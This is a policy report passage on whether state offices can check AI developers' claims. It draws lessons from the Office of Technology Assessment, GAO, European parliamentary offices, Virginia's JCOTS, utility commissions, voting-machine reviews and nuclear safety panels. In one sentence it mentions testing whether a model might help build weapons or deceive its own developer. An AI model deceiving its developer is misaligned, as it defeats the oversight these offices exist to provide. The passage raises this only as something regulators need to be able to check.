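A short record without rejections proves little. Suppose one model report in twenty contains a claim that a competent reviewer would reject, and an office receives fifteen reports a year, as in the earlier hours budget. The chance that none of the first year's reports contains such a claim is 0.95^15, or about 46%. After three years and 45 reports, it is about 10%. By then Shapiro's presumption would seem fair, unless the companies' work was much better than this example assumes.

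Other signs appear sooner, and each of them can mislead.

| Question about the body | Sign of dependence | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evidence in its files? | The developer chose all of it | The office asked for more and lacks the power to insist |
| Whom does it call when it doesn't understand something? | Only the company that wrote the document | Nobody else may see the document |
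| How closely do its memos follow the company's wording? | Whole passages match | Technical language leaves little room to rephrase |
| Can its staff explain a decision without the company present? | They refer questions back to the company | The person who handled the file has left |
| What would happen if the company stopped helping? | Reviews would stop | The office is new and still hiring |

An auditor or legislative committee with access to the files could answer most of these questions in a few days. They could check the memos with the word-count method that political scientists use to detect copied bills. The innocent explanations should become less convincing with time, and an office that is still hiring in its fourth year is dependent on industry help, whatever the reason.

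Of the three, only California's office has had time to build much of a record, since New York's law does not take effect until January 2027 and Illinois will not require safety frameworks and audits until 2028. All three states could include in their yearly incident reports how many technical claims their staff questioned and how many they rejected, without revealing trade secrets.

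## Technology assessment offices

A state office that wants to check a developer's explanation needs expert advice from someone other than the developer. Congress had a similar problem with government scientists. In 1963, Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees too often got their expert advice from the people who had conceived a program and would spend the money if Congress approved it.

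Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to have experts of its own. Technology assessment is expert analysis, prepared for lawmakers, of a technology's likely effects and of policy choices. OTA did this work, with regular help from industry, until Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

### From request to report

Most assessments by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), a chair could make a request alone, or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. OTA's governing board could also request a study, as could its director after consulting the board, but other members of Congress could not. OTA still received many more requests than it could handle, as Graves and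 Schuman noted in *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2020).

The board of the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, plus OTA's nonvoting director. Its chair alternated between the two chambers. The board set OTA's policies and could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote. Executive agencies had to give OTA the information it asked for.

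Once the board had approved a study, a small staff team ran it with an outside advisory panel. OTA deliberately chose panel members who disagreed with each other, including people from the affected industries. The panel criticized the team's plans and drafts, but the staff wrote the report and did not need its agreement. Contractors supplied more specialized papers. OTA often hired them early to help define the study, then changed what it wanted from them. OTA said this was the main reason some contracts ran over budget.

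Outside reviewers then checked the draft. The finished report, which could run to hundreds of pages, set out several policy options with their advantages and drawbacks but did not recommend one. The whole process took eighteen months on average.

From 1985, Congress limited the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to 143 employees. Its reported staffing reached 210 in 1993, but that figure may include contractors. Its budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, its last full budget. OTA produced about 750 publications, or roughly 34 a year, including full assessments, background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings. At that rate, the 1995 budget comes to about $625,000 per publication, though a full assessment must have cost much more than a short paper.

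The advisory panels gave OTA a fairly safe way to use industry's knowledge. When a company's engineer made a doubtful claim, a rival or critic in the room could challenge it, and the staff could follow up. An official who gets a private briefing from an AI developer has no such protection. State offices could copy the panels for general questions, such as what a good safety test looks like. Using panels to review incident reports would be harder, because a developer would object to showing its reports to competitors.

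### The missile defense paper

OTA's most controversial paper was a 1984 background paper on space-based beam weapons by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became Secretary of Defense. It was about President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield the country from ballistic missiles. Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, said decades later that OTA had found it "pretty clear" that missile defense wouldn't work as claimed.

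Experts from the missile defense program and from Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the paper's accuracy, and the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw it. OTA's director, John Gibbons, had three outside analysts review the paper. They commended it and advised him not to withdraw it, and he didn't. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied that the three were unsympathetic to missile defense and accused some OTA staff of trying to discredit the program.

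OTA showed technical capacity in this case even though the law that created it barred it from running laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities.

Carter could rely on calculation because the relevant physics was well understood. Anyone with the right training could work out how much power a laser needed to destroy a missile at a given distance. Nobody can yet calculate from published theory whether a new AI model will help someone make a weapon or deceive its own developer. Someone has to run the model. Technology assessment offices mostly synthesize what other people already know and do not test products, so an office like OTA would have to rely on whoever ran it. Its staff could still find gaps in a developer's reasoning, as METR's reviewers did with Anthropic's risk report.

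### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won control of the House in 1994 after promising to cut waste, starting with Congress. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker, wanted to eliminate a congressional agency to give his party the moral authority for deeper cuts elsewhere. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost less than 1% of the legislative branch budget and had few defenders outside the committees it served. Graves and Schuman consider the symbolic value of this saving by far the most important reason for the closure, ahead of resentment over missile defense and a belief that the staff leaned left. The Heritage Foundation's witness at a 1995 hearing argued for abolishing OTA but acknowledged that it did "good work and useful work."

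In the House debate, Representative Ron Packard argued that OTA duplicated the work of other agencies, including the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, and the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programs. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors and accountants, "not scientists", and that the research service was already busy. An attempt to move OTA's work into the research service nearly succeeded, but the Librarian of Congress, whose library houses the service, opposed it.

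The complaint about speed was at least partly fair. Robert Walker, a former chair of the House science committee, said that reports too often arrived well after Congress had decided. OTA's defenders answered that it also gave briefings and testimony and wrote shorter papers. Holt said in 2006 that many of the reports were still useful.

Delay matters more for some questions than for others. An AI developer that releases three models a year, as in the earlier hours budget, will release four or five during an eighteen-month study. A report on the dangers of one model would be out of date when published, but a report on how to choose an independent auditor might be useful for years.

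The charge of bias is harder to assess. By 1977, OTA's first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a *New York Times* columnist had accused Senator Edward Kennedy of taking the office over. Board members had their own aides working inside OTA. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), the board responded by giving up its role in hiring and in choosing advisory panels. Gibbons, who became director in 1979, prioritized staying out of partisan fights. By 1988, the Associated Press had run a headline calling OTA a "nonpartisan player".

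That same year, Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's missile defense work "pernicious and distorted". Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, did not find such suspicion surprising, because one party had dominated Congress throughout OTA's existence. The scholar Richard Sclove made a more basic criticism, that OTA made its work look more objective than any policy analysis can be. Deciding which effects to study and what counts as a benefit involves value judgments. A board with equal numbers from each party can keep those judgments from favoring one side too obviously, but it can't remove them.

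Another reason for the closure, according to the Federation of American Scientists, is that too few members ever used OTA. This is probably true, as is the evidence that OTA had more requests than it could handle, because committee chairs wanted more studies than it could produce, while most other members had never been able to request one and had little reason to defend it. An AI office that answers only to a governor or one committee chair could end up with equally few defenders.

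### Congress's shortage of expertise

In 2018, Congress ordered a study of whether it needed a new source of scientific advice. The National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises governments on management, published it in November 2019. As Thomas reported in *Study Complicates Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office* (2019), the study found that congressional staffs had shrunk since the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed, while their responsibilities had grown. Pay had stagnated, and experienced people were leaving for lobbying firms and think tanks. Some staff the researchers contacted said they were too busy to talk. Only one sitting member of Congress, the physicist Bill Foster, gave an interview.

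The study recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service instead of reviving OTA, on the grounds that an office like OTA would be a strong source of advice but would be hard to set up and could fall to the same kind of political attack. It also proposed a congressional science adviser with a small office, and more scientists on committee staffs. The reasoning was that better reports are of little use to people without the time or training to absorb them. An aide to Representative Mark Takano, who led the campaign to revive OTA, objected that a lone adviser would be much easier to abolish than an office with a bipartisan board behind it.

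In practice, Congress chose GAO. The agency had produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, when it set up a separate science team. It planned to spend $15 million expanding the team in 2020, according to Nextgov's *GAO Will Pour $15 Million Into New Tech Assessment Office in 2020* (2019). The team grew from 49 people in 2019 to 129 by July 2022. In March 2025, GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projected 175 for that year, including 42 with PhDs.

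Those 42 would be 24% of the team. In 1995, Senator Charles Grassley told colleagues that 58% of OTA's staff had doctorates in science and engineering, while only 4% of GAO's staff had doctorates in any subject. The new team is therefore far more scientific than the GAO that Grassley described, though less so than OTA.

GAO also works faster than OTA did on some requests. Its two-page explainers take three months, and it can advise a member in as little as 24 hours. It still depends on outsiders for its longer assessments. GAO (2022) counted 280 leading experts who contributed to 19 assessments, or about 15 per assessment. GAO says it has "substantially closed" the gaps the 2019 study found in Congress's scientific advice. It said this in a report to the committees that set its budget, so an outside assessment would be more convincing.

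GAO has published assessments of how companies build, train and sell generative AI, and of its effects on people and the environment. The 15 staff in its Innovation Lab develop data tools and contribute hands-on expertise to its AI reports. This work gives Congress a decent source of explanations, but no way to check whether a developer's claim about its newest model is true.

### The threat to GAO

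Putting technology assessment inside a larger agency has not kept it out of politics. In June 2025, a House subcommittee voted to cut GAO's budget by 48%, to $415 million, the news site MeriTalk reported. GAO was investigating whether the Trump administration could legally withhold money that Congress had approved. Democrats on the subcommittee attributed the cut to White House anger over those investigations, which had almost nothing to do with science.

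Gene Dodaro, then head of GAO, warned that the agency would lose 63% of its staff under the proposal. In a letter quoted in *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025), he wrote that GAO would have to stop all technical assistance to Congress and cut back investment in science and technology. The Senate committee voted to keep GAO's funding roughly level, and the final 2026 budget did so, at $811.9 million.

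In May 2026, the House appropriations committee tried again to cut GAO's funding, approving a bill that would give it $611.9 million for the following year, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026). The committee voted 33 to 27 against an amendment to restore some of the money, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026) records. In November, Republican leaders of the Senate committee proposed $860 million. Heller reported in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (2026) that temporary funding runs out on December 11, so the outcome is still open.

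GAO has been losing staff even though its funding has not been cut. Its acting head asked for $860 million while planning for 10.2% fewer staff than at the end of fiscal year 2024, because several years of flat funding had not kept up with pay and other costs (Brown, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, 2026).

A state that places AI experts inside a larger agency also risks exposing them to disputes unrelated to their work. For example, a dispute over its parent agency's regulation of banks could hurt New York's DIGIT, although fees from developers offer it some protection. A separate office would avoid such disputes, but OTA's closure shows how easily a legislature can abolish a small agency when it is looking for cuts.

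### The 2026 revival bill

Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a new board. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left the money out. Takano's first bill to modernize the office, introduced that year, had 50 Democratic cosponsors and one Republican. The next two versions had 31 and 11 cosponsors, all Democrats.

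On October 29, 2026, Representative Takano introduced another version of the bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology, with three Democrats and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, who has a master's degree in artificial intelligence. U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition to Create* (2026) says the office would help members with subjects including AI, fusion energy and biotechnology. The sponsors had about two months to pass the bill before the session ended, or they would have to start again in the new Congress.

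The bill is meant to fix OTA's slowness by requiring answers within two weeks. The office could borrow scientists and engineers from universities, industry or research groups for up to a year, according to Will's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (2026). The bill does not specify a budget, but supporters most recently asked for $6 million.

A budget of $6 million would pay for a much smaller office than the original Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In 1995, OTA spent about $234,000 per permanent employee in 2019 dollars. At that rate, adjusted for inflation since 2019, the budget would cover roughly 20 people. If each question took one person two weeks, they could answer about 500 a year, slightly less than one for each member of Congress, and would have no time for other work.

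Two weeks is enough time to explain what a safety framework is or summarize the arguments for mandatory audits, but not to recruit a panel of people who disagree, have them criticize a draft and then send the draft out for review, which is how OTA earned much of its trust. The staffing plan also suits short answers better than long studies, because someone who stays for a year can't finish an eighteen-month assessment. Someone on leave from an AI company would also be a poor choice to review that company's claims.

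### Smaller offices in Europe

Several European parliaments set up similar offices after studying OTA. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) began in 1989 with private donations, and Parliament took over the funding a few years later. Its best-known product is a four-page briefing. To prepare one, an adviser or a PhD student on a three-month placement interviews academics, companies, officials and campaign groups, then sends a draft to outside reviewers. The students bring current knowledge at little cost to Parliament, and the permanent advisers keep standards consistent.

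Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has had an Office of Technology Assessment (TAB) since 1990. It pays a research institute in Karlsruhe to run the office under renewable contracts. The parliament's research committee chooses the subjects, usually by agreement between the parties. TAB then commissions papers from outside experts, and its own staff turn them into a report. Most major reports take a year or two, but TAB published a background paper on language models in April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT.

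The European figures in this table are approximate, and the budget for POST is an estimate based on the size of its staff.

| Office | Staff | Yearly budget | Main product | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, mid-1990s | 143 permanent, plus contractors | $21 million | Full assessment | 18 months to 2 years |
| GAO science team, 2025 | 175 (projected) | Part of GAO's $812 million | Assessments and two-page explainers | 3 months for an explainer |
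| POST | Fewer than 20, plus PhD students | About £1 million | Four-page briefing | A few months |
| TAB | About a dozen researchers | About €2 million | Report to a committee | 1 to 2 years |

POST and TAB have both lasted three decades longer than OTA. Their low cost probably helped, as did their practice of leaving recommendations to politicians or presenting them as options, but OTA was also cheap by congressional standards and made no recommendations. Denmark's Board of Technology, admired for inviting ordinary citizens to question experts, lost its state funding after 2011 and continued as a private foundation. A small office seems to last mainly when members of several parties find it useful and nobody powerful needs to make a symbolic budget cut.

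For most states, the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) is a more realistic model than the US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). A part-time legislator could learn from a four-page POST-style briefing what a test for dangerous capabilities involves, why a good score may prove little, and what to ask a company's lobbyist, but she still would not know whether the company had run its own tests properly.

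### Science advice in state legislatures

States tried to build such offices in the 1970s with money from the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds basic research. After supporting a few experiments with science advisers in legislatures, the foundation began a larger program in 1977. Governors and legislatures could each get about $25,000 (roughly $130,000 today) to plan how they would obtain scientific advice. Most states took part, but only some received money to carry out their plans, and the program ended in the early 1980s.

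Many legislatures then dropped their science posts or merged them into general research staff, though a few, including New York's, kept a dedicated unit. The grants were too small and brief to show whether state science offices can work. But they suggest that a legislature that accepts temporary money for an AI adviser should decide at the start who will pay when the money runs out.

Newer programs mostly rely on fellowships. California's yearlong placements have inspired similar programs in other states. Missouri's program is more relevant to part-time bodies, because its legislature meets only from January to May. Since 2020, the nonprofit MOST Policy Initiative has employed fellows who give legislators of both parties summaries of research relevant to pending bills. Donations and grants pay for much of this work, so it could be as temporary as the programs of the 1970s.

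Fellows can help a legislature that has no scientists by finding university researchers who know a subject, explaining technical terms before a hearing, and warning a bill's sponsor that a definition will soon be obsolete. But a fellow who has just finished a PhD in chemistry may know no more about testing AI models than the legislators do.

The California Council on Science and Technology, which runs that state's fellowships, is probably the closest thing a state has to OTA. Universities founded it in 1988 at the legislature's request, and it brings together outside experts to answer questions from state officials. In 2010, legislators asked it whether radio waves from new "smart" electricity meters were dangerous. The council's experts reviewed existing research and concluded that federal limits protected people from the known effects, which come from heating, but that evidence on other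 possible effects was inconclusive.

Daniel Hirsch, who taught nuclear policy at the University of California, Santa Cruz, objected that the draft took its exposure estimates largely from a brochure by a research institute funded by the electricity industry. The council may still have been right about the risk. But an engineer with the right instrument could have measured exposure from some meters in people's homes within a few days, giving legislators figures that did not come from the industry.

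## State technical commissions and their staff

Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) has twelve part-time legislators and two employees. It obtained its own figures on home internet service, though not on AI, by working in 2025 with University of California researchers who analyzed broadband data for the whole state. The ten-month study found that prices were fairly consistent across Virginia but high compared with the cost of an affordable plan. According to JCOTS's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), the members then endorsed none of the study's six recommendations and passed five of them to another council.

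JCOTS can only advise, while public utility commissions can refuse a company's price increase and the officials who certify voting machines can keep a product out of elections.

### Virginia's two-person commission

For more than twenty years, JCOTS relied on lawyers from the Virginia legislature's general drafting and research service. *VA HB1199* (2024) let it hire its own staff. JCOTS appointed Jodi Kuhn as executive director that September, and she hired a chief policy analyst, Kira Allmann, who had researched access to broadband.

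The money came in the same year. Virginia General Assembly's *Budget Bill* (2024) shows $232,887 a year for fiscal 2023 and 2024. Virginia General Assembly's *JCOTS Operating Support* (2024) explains an extra $200,000 a year, which helped bring the total to $456,028. The budget had listed two positions before the increase, so a position in a state budget isn't always filled.

JCOTS has since tried twice to double its staff. In November 2024, Kuhn showed members five other legislative commissions with between three and eleven employees, and they agreed to ask for two more. They endorsed the idea again a year later. Virginia General Assembly's *JCOTS Operational Support* (2026) then requested $338,450 a year, but the enacted budget did not include it. Virginia General Assembly's *Budget Bill* (2026) gives JCOTS $486,878 for fiscal 2027 and $461,878 for fiscal 2028. The legislature's Joint Legislative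 Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) gets $6.4 million a year, about thirteen times as much.

Two employees have still noticeably increased JCOTS's output. Its *Reports* page lists only two reports dated between 2019 and 2023, one on consumer data and one on accessible digital tools. In 2025, the staff and temporary fellows presented eight pieces of work, from short briefs to the broadband study. The pandemic and changes in what legislators asked for may explain some of the increase, but most of it probably came from having people whose only job was this work.

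Much of the work has been about AI. *Overview on the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA) and AI* (Sarte, Jansson and Lesemann, 2025) lists a general report on AI policy from November 2024 and four shorter ones from 2025, on chatbots, the labeling of AI-generated content, healthcare and training data. Members endorsed all seven legislative proposals in the healthcare study. JCOTS published another report on chatbots in 2026, which Allmann discussed in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action*. *Virginia lawmakers hope to change the way we chat with AI bots* (Thompson, 2026) reports that in October of that year state lawmakers approved priorities for regulating chatbots, including child safety and parental controls.

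JCOTS depends heavily on temporary help. Two of its three bill studies in 2025 came from fellows on a twelve-week program for scientists and engineers. The agenda for its August 2026 meeting, *Full Commission Meeting* (2026), scheduled a fellow to present a study on app stores and a college intern to present one on government web addresses. These placements are much shorter than California's yearlong fellowships, so turnover is an even bigger problem for JCOTS.

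JCOTS also gets some of its expertise from industry. Before it had its own staff, a Microsoft policy director briefed members on trust in AI, and the film industry's trade association explained the dangers of copying actors' voices and faces. JCOTS's *Annual Report of Activities* (2024) also records talks by academics, lawyers and the doctoral students who introduced members to machine learning. Members don't accept every proposal that industry supports. In December 2025 they declined to endorse a bill on cryptocurrency kiosks that its sponsor had developed with industry experts, because he had not yet settled basic matters such as the limits on fees. That decision was sensible but needed no technical expertise. Neither annual report describes JCOTS testing an AI system or rejecting a developer's claim about one.

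Its advice has also had limited effect on the hardest AI question it has taken up, the regulation of private developers of high-risk AI. In 2024 it endorsed a bill on the subject "in concept", before the final text was ready. The legislature passed a version the following year, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it.

### A $25,000 study of AI verification

In 2026 the legislature gave JCOTS a task much closer to judging advanced AI. The commission must work out whether Virginia should have a framework for independent verification organizations, outside bodies that would check whether AI models or applications meet safety standards. An earlier version of Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) would have written these organizations into the law governing the state's technology agency, but lawmakers reduced it to a study. The bill passed 84–14 and 40–0, according to Fathom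 (2026), a group that promotes independent verification. The chair of JCOTS was one of the bill's two sponsors.

The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* gave the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) until November 1, 2026, to consider how large the risks from AI used in Virginia are, whether anyone can measure them, how well existing safeguards work, what other states do, and what a framework would cost. If JCOTS recommended a framework, it also had to assess whether the state could license verifiers and which agency might run the framework.

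The Virginia General Assembly provided $25,000 for this work, according to *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). JCOTS costs about $231,000 a year per position, so the money covers less than six weeks of one employee's time. In December 2025, Kuhn told members that the staff could manage one full study in 2026, along with some briefs. They had already chosen a roadmap for regulating AI as the full study.

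Two capable generalists could compare other states' laws and interview testing organizations in that time. Whether anyone can measure the risks is a much harder question, which institutes with a hundred technical staff have only partly answered. JCOTS would have to rely on those institutes, on the developers, or on groups that want to become verifiers. Choosing well among them requires some of the expertise the study is meant to help the state obtain.

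Other parts of Virginia's government have the same shortage. JCOTS's *Government Organizational Structure* (2025) examined whether the Attorney General's office could enforce technology laws. It found that the office had no section dedicated to emerging technology and recommended creating one with lawyers and support staff. In October 2026, *Report calls for more expertise to regulate AI's use within state government* (Dickens, 2026) covered a call for more expertise in drafting AI laws as well. JLARC has more funding to build that expertise, and it has directed its staff to review how Virginia uses and regulates AI (JLARC, 2026). But its legal right to information covers state agencies, so a developer in California could refuse its requests.

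### How utility commissions check a company's figures

Every state has a public utility commission, and most have regulated the prices of privately owned electricity companies for about a century. Their staff include engineers, accountants and economists, and in many states fees on the utilities pay for them.

When an electricity company wants to raise its prices, it has to file its costs and justify them. The commission then works out how much the company may collect:

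allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate of return × rate base)

The rate base is roughly the value of the power plants, wires and other equipment the company has paid for and not yet written off. The rate of return is what its lenders and shareholders may earn on that value. If the rate base is $10 billion, cutting the rate of return by half a percentage point saves customers $50 million a year, enough to pay the salaries of many economists.

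The commission's staff can demand the records behind each figure. In a contested case they usually file their own testimony, and lawyers question the company's witnesses under oath. Consumer advocates and large customers can bring experts too. The company generally has to prove that its costs are reasonable, and standard accounting rules make its figures comparable with those of other utilities. If an engineer shows that a new substation is unnecessary, the commission can refuse to let the company charge customers for it.

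Political scientists have long asked whether these arrangements make commissions independent. William Gormley studied regulators, utility executives and consumer advocates in twelve states for *The Politics of Public Utility Regulation* (1983). He argued that influence depended on how technical an issue was. Volunteer consumer groups could win on simple, visible issues, such as when a company may cut off a customer. Complex issues favored people with professional staff, so government-funded consumer advocates, who had their own lawyers and economists, did better on them. A commission's staff also mattered more on subjects that commissioners found harder to follow.

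William Berry reached a compatible conclusion by comparing the states statistically in *An Alternative to the Capture Theory of Regulation* (1984). He rejected the idea that utilities inevitably control their regulators, and linked commissions' resources to their independence from the companies. But well-funded commissions tend to be in large, wealthy states, which also have better-organized consumers and more newspapers, and any of these could make commissions tougher, rather than their funding.

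Newer research supports part of this. *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy in the electric utility sector* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2014) found that states with a consumer advocate allowed utilities lower returns. A second public body with its own experts arguing against the company therefore seems to help, but no state has created one for frontier AI.

But utility commissions don't always get the right answer, even with subpoena powers, trained economists and a hundred years of practice. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2022) compared decades of utility decisions with the cost of raising money in financial markets. That cost had fallen a long way since the 1980s, but the returns that commissions allowed had fallen much less. Depending on the benchmark, the average return on shareholders' money was 0.5 to 5.5 percentage points too high.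 The range is wide because nobody can observe the "correct" return directly.

### Data centers and commission staff

California's utility commission has well over a thousand employees, while some small states have a few dozen to cover electricity, gas, water and telephones. *The People Element*, by the energy nonprofit RMI, describes how commissions struggle to recruit and keep trained people, who can earn more at utilities and consulting firms.

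Data centers have given commissions more work and made it harder. Commissions used to forecast fairly slow growth in electricity demand. Now a utility may ask for several new power plants at once because technology companies say they will build data centers, some of which never get built. Staff have to judge how many of these projects will go ahead, and a mistake could leave households paying for unused plants for decades.

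In 2025, Georgia Power, the state's largest utility, asked the Georgia Public Service Commission to let it add about 10,000 megawatts of capacity, mostly for data centers. The commission's staff and their consultants analyzed the forecast and initially recommended approving only about a third of the request, warning that the full amount could add $20 or more to a typical monthly bill. The staff then reached a settlement with the company, which promised some protection for household customers, and in December the five elected commissioners approved essentially the whole request. The promised protections may have justified that decision, but the staff's technical capacity is only useful to the public if someone with authority is prepared to act on their objections.

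Ohio made it expensive for developers to exaggerate how much electricity they would need, so its commission's staff did not have to work out which ones were exaggerating. In July 2025 the commission approved rules requiring large new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they reserve, even if they use less. Many developers then withdrew, and the utility's list of proposed projects shrank from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000.

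AI regulators could borrow that idea for some commitments, for example by fining a developer that breaks a specific promise in its safety framework. It would work less well for claims about danger, since a company may sincerely believe that its model is safe and be wrong. Utilities are also easier to regulate because money can be counted under common accounting rules and because a utility needs approval before it acts, while an AI developer can release a model without it.

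### Who checks a voting machine

Voting machines are a closer match, because private companies sell them with secret software and officials have to decide whether to trust them. But the state is the customer, so it has more leverage than it has over an AI developer.

Until the mid-2000s, an association of state election directors ran the national approval scheme for voting machines. Manufacturers paid private laboratories to test their machines against federal standards, and volunteers from the association reviewed the results. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 created a federal Election Assistance Commission, which took over the scheme, and a fifteen-member committee to develop the technical guidelines. Committee members receive travel expenses but no pay, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology provides the chair and technical staff. Manufacturers still choose and pay the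 laboratories, but the commission now accredits them and makes the final decision on certification. States may require federal certification, add their own tests or ignore the scheme.

The unpaid committee could draw on full-time scientists, which a typical state AI task force cannot, but the work was still slow. The federal commission adopted the second major version of the guidelines in February 2021 and did not certify a machine under that version until 2025.

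The old laboratories had serious weaknesses. In 2006 the federal commission refused interim accreditation to Ciber, which had tested much of the country's voting software, because Ciber could not document that it had run all the required tests. The public found out about the refusal from the *New York Times* the following January. By then many states had been using machines Ciber had approved.

A few states also had examiners of their own, often academics working part-time. In 1997 Douglas Jones, a computer scientist at the University of Iowa who served on his state's board of examiners, asked a manufacturer how its touchscreen machine protected votes. He learned that every machine used the same encryption key, so anyone who extracted it from one could attack the others. He told the company that this was unacceptable. The software later changed hands and leaked onto the internet. In 2003,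 *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System*, by Kohno, Stubblefield, Rubin and Wallach, reported that the software still used the shared key.

Jones's case is about the best evidence available that a part-time official can catch a technical flaw that full-time testers miss. It also shows that catching the flaw may achieve little. Jones knew enough to reject the company's design, but he had no staff to check later versions and no way to make other states listen.

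State examiners' findings can lead a state to reject a voting system that has federal approval. In January 2020 Texas refused to certify a federally approved Dominion system, citing hardware and software problems that its examiners had seen during testing. The refusal doesn't show that the system miscounted votes. Georgia had approved the same system, and its hand count of the 2020 presidential vote confirmed the machines' result.

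### California's 2007 review

In 2007, California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, ordered a review of voting systems that the state had already certified. The University of California organized it under Matt Bishop, a computer scientist at its Davis campus, and David Wagner of Berkeley. Teams examined systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. Some read the source code, some, known as red teams, attacked working machines, and others studied the manuals and checked whether disabled voters could use the equipment.

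The teams had the source code, the manufacturers' documents and the machines for a few weeks. They published their main findings and put the details that would help an attacker into confidential appendices.

The reviewers found serious security flaws in all three voting systems. The red teams got past both physical and software protections. In Diebold's system, the code reviewers concluded that someone with brief access to one machine could introduce a virus that would reach the county's central computer and then spread to other machines at the next election. None of the three systems met the legal accessibility requirements.

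Sequoia called the exercise "an unrealistic worst case scenario evaluation". The manufacturers complained that no real attacker would have weeks alone with a machine and its source code. County election officials objected that the teams had ignored the locks, seals and poll workers that protect machines during an election. They also feared having to replace equipment in the six months before the February 2008 presidential primary.

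These objections have some merit. A successful attack in a laboratory doesn't show that anyone has changed an election, and good procedures would make many of the attacks harder. Some reviewers had criticized electronic voting before, which may have affected which flaws they considered serious. But poll workers could not see a virus inside a machine, and a dishonest insider might well have time and access. Bishop noted that the teams had been short of time and had probably missed other flaws, so the review may have understated the machines' flaws.

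Bowen withdrew the systems' approval in August and immediately restored it with conditions. Counties could generally use only one Diebold or Sequoia touchscreen machine at each polling place, mainly for disabled voters, and had to count its paper records by hand. Bowen also withdrew approval of a system from another manufacturer, ES&S, which had not supplied what the reviewers needed in time, and restored it only after a separate review. The risk of losing the state's business gave manufacturers a much stronger incentive to hand over source code than a request alone would have.

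Later that year, Ohio commissioned a similar review, which also found serious flaws in every system it examined. The review cost $1.9 million, about four years of JCOTS's budget. Reviewing AI models this way might cost more, and the results might go out of date sooner. A voting machine's software is supposed to stay the same until officials approve a change, while an AI developer may release several models a year. Reviewers can also find a shared encryption key by reading source code, but nobody can find a dangerous ability by reading the billions of numbers in an AI model.

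### Permanent staff, money and access

The table compares how these bodies worked and what each did when it had a chance to use its own judgment.

| Body | Technical staff | Source of money | Access to evidence | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JCOTS | Two policy staff, plus fellows and interns | State taxes | Public sources and volunteers | Got its own broadband data, but tested no AI system |
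| Georgia's utility commission | Permanent staff and consultants | Mainly state budget | Company records and sworn testimony | Staff challenged a forecast, then settled |
| Vendor-paid voting laboratories | Permanent | Manufacturers | Machines and source code | Approved systems with serious flaws |
| Iowa's voting examiners | Part-time experts | State | Demonstrations and answers from the company | Found a flaw that the company did not fix |
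| California's 2007 teams | Temporary academics | State contract | Machines, source code and documents | Found serious flaws in all three systems |

Access has the strongest support of the three features. The utility staff and the California teams could both examine evidence that companies would rather have kept private, and California could punish companies that delayed. But the laboratories also had the source code. They worked for the manufacturers and mostly tested against a fixed list of requirements, while the university teams worked for the state and could attack the machines however they liked. These cases don't show which of those differences mattered more.

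Temporary academics found more flaws in a few weeks than laboratories had in years, so finding flaws did not require permanent staff. The academics did need an official with the authority to hire them, obtain the machines and act on the results. Permanent employees become more important afterwards, when someone has to check whether a company has fixed a problem. Iowa's experience with the encryption key suggests that a flaw can go unfixed without them.

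The case for secure funding is weaker because its effect is hard to separate from the effects of a body's size and legal powers. Steady money from the manufacturers did not make the laboratories independent. Secure funding probably helps utility commissions keep experienced engineers, and JCOTS could plan more ambitious work if it did not have to ask for two extra employees every year. New York's fee on AI developers could pay for permanent staff, but they would still need a legal right to test the models or to send in people who can test them.

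## Part-time expert panels with paid staff

Since about 1990, a part-time panel of three has reviewed safety at Diablo Canyon, California's last operating nuclear power plant. The members can't give orders to anyone who works there, but they can enter the plant and question its staff. Paid consultants help them, and electricity customers cover the cost. Few AI task forces have any of these advantages. Most of the evidence that part-time experts can oversee a complex technology comes from nuclear panels like this one.

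The table compares the Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee with three other bodies. New Mexico's Environmental Evaluation Group, a full-time team, checked a federal nuclear waste repository until 2004. The US Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board reviews the Department of Energy's plans for spent nuclear fuel. The European Union's scientific panel advises the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The details for Diablo Canyon come mainly from the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution E-5460* (2026), and those for the EU panel from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025).

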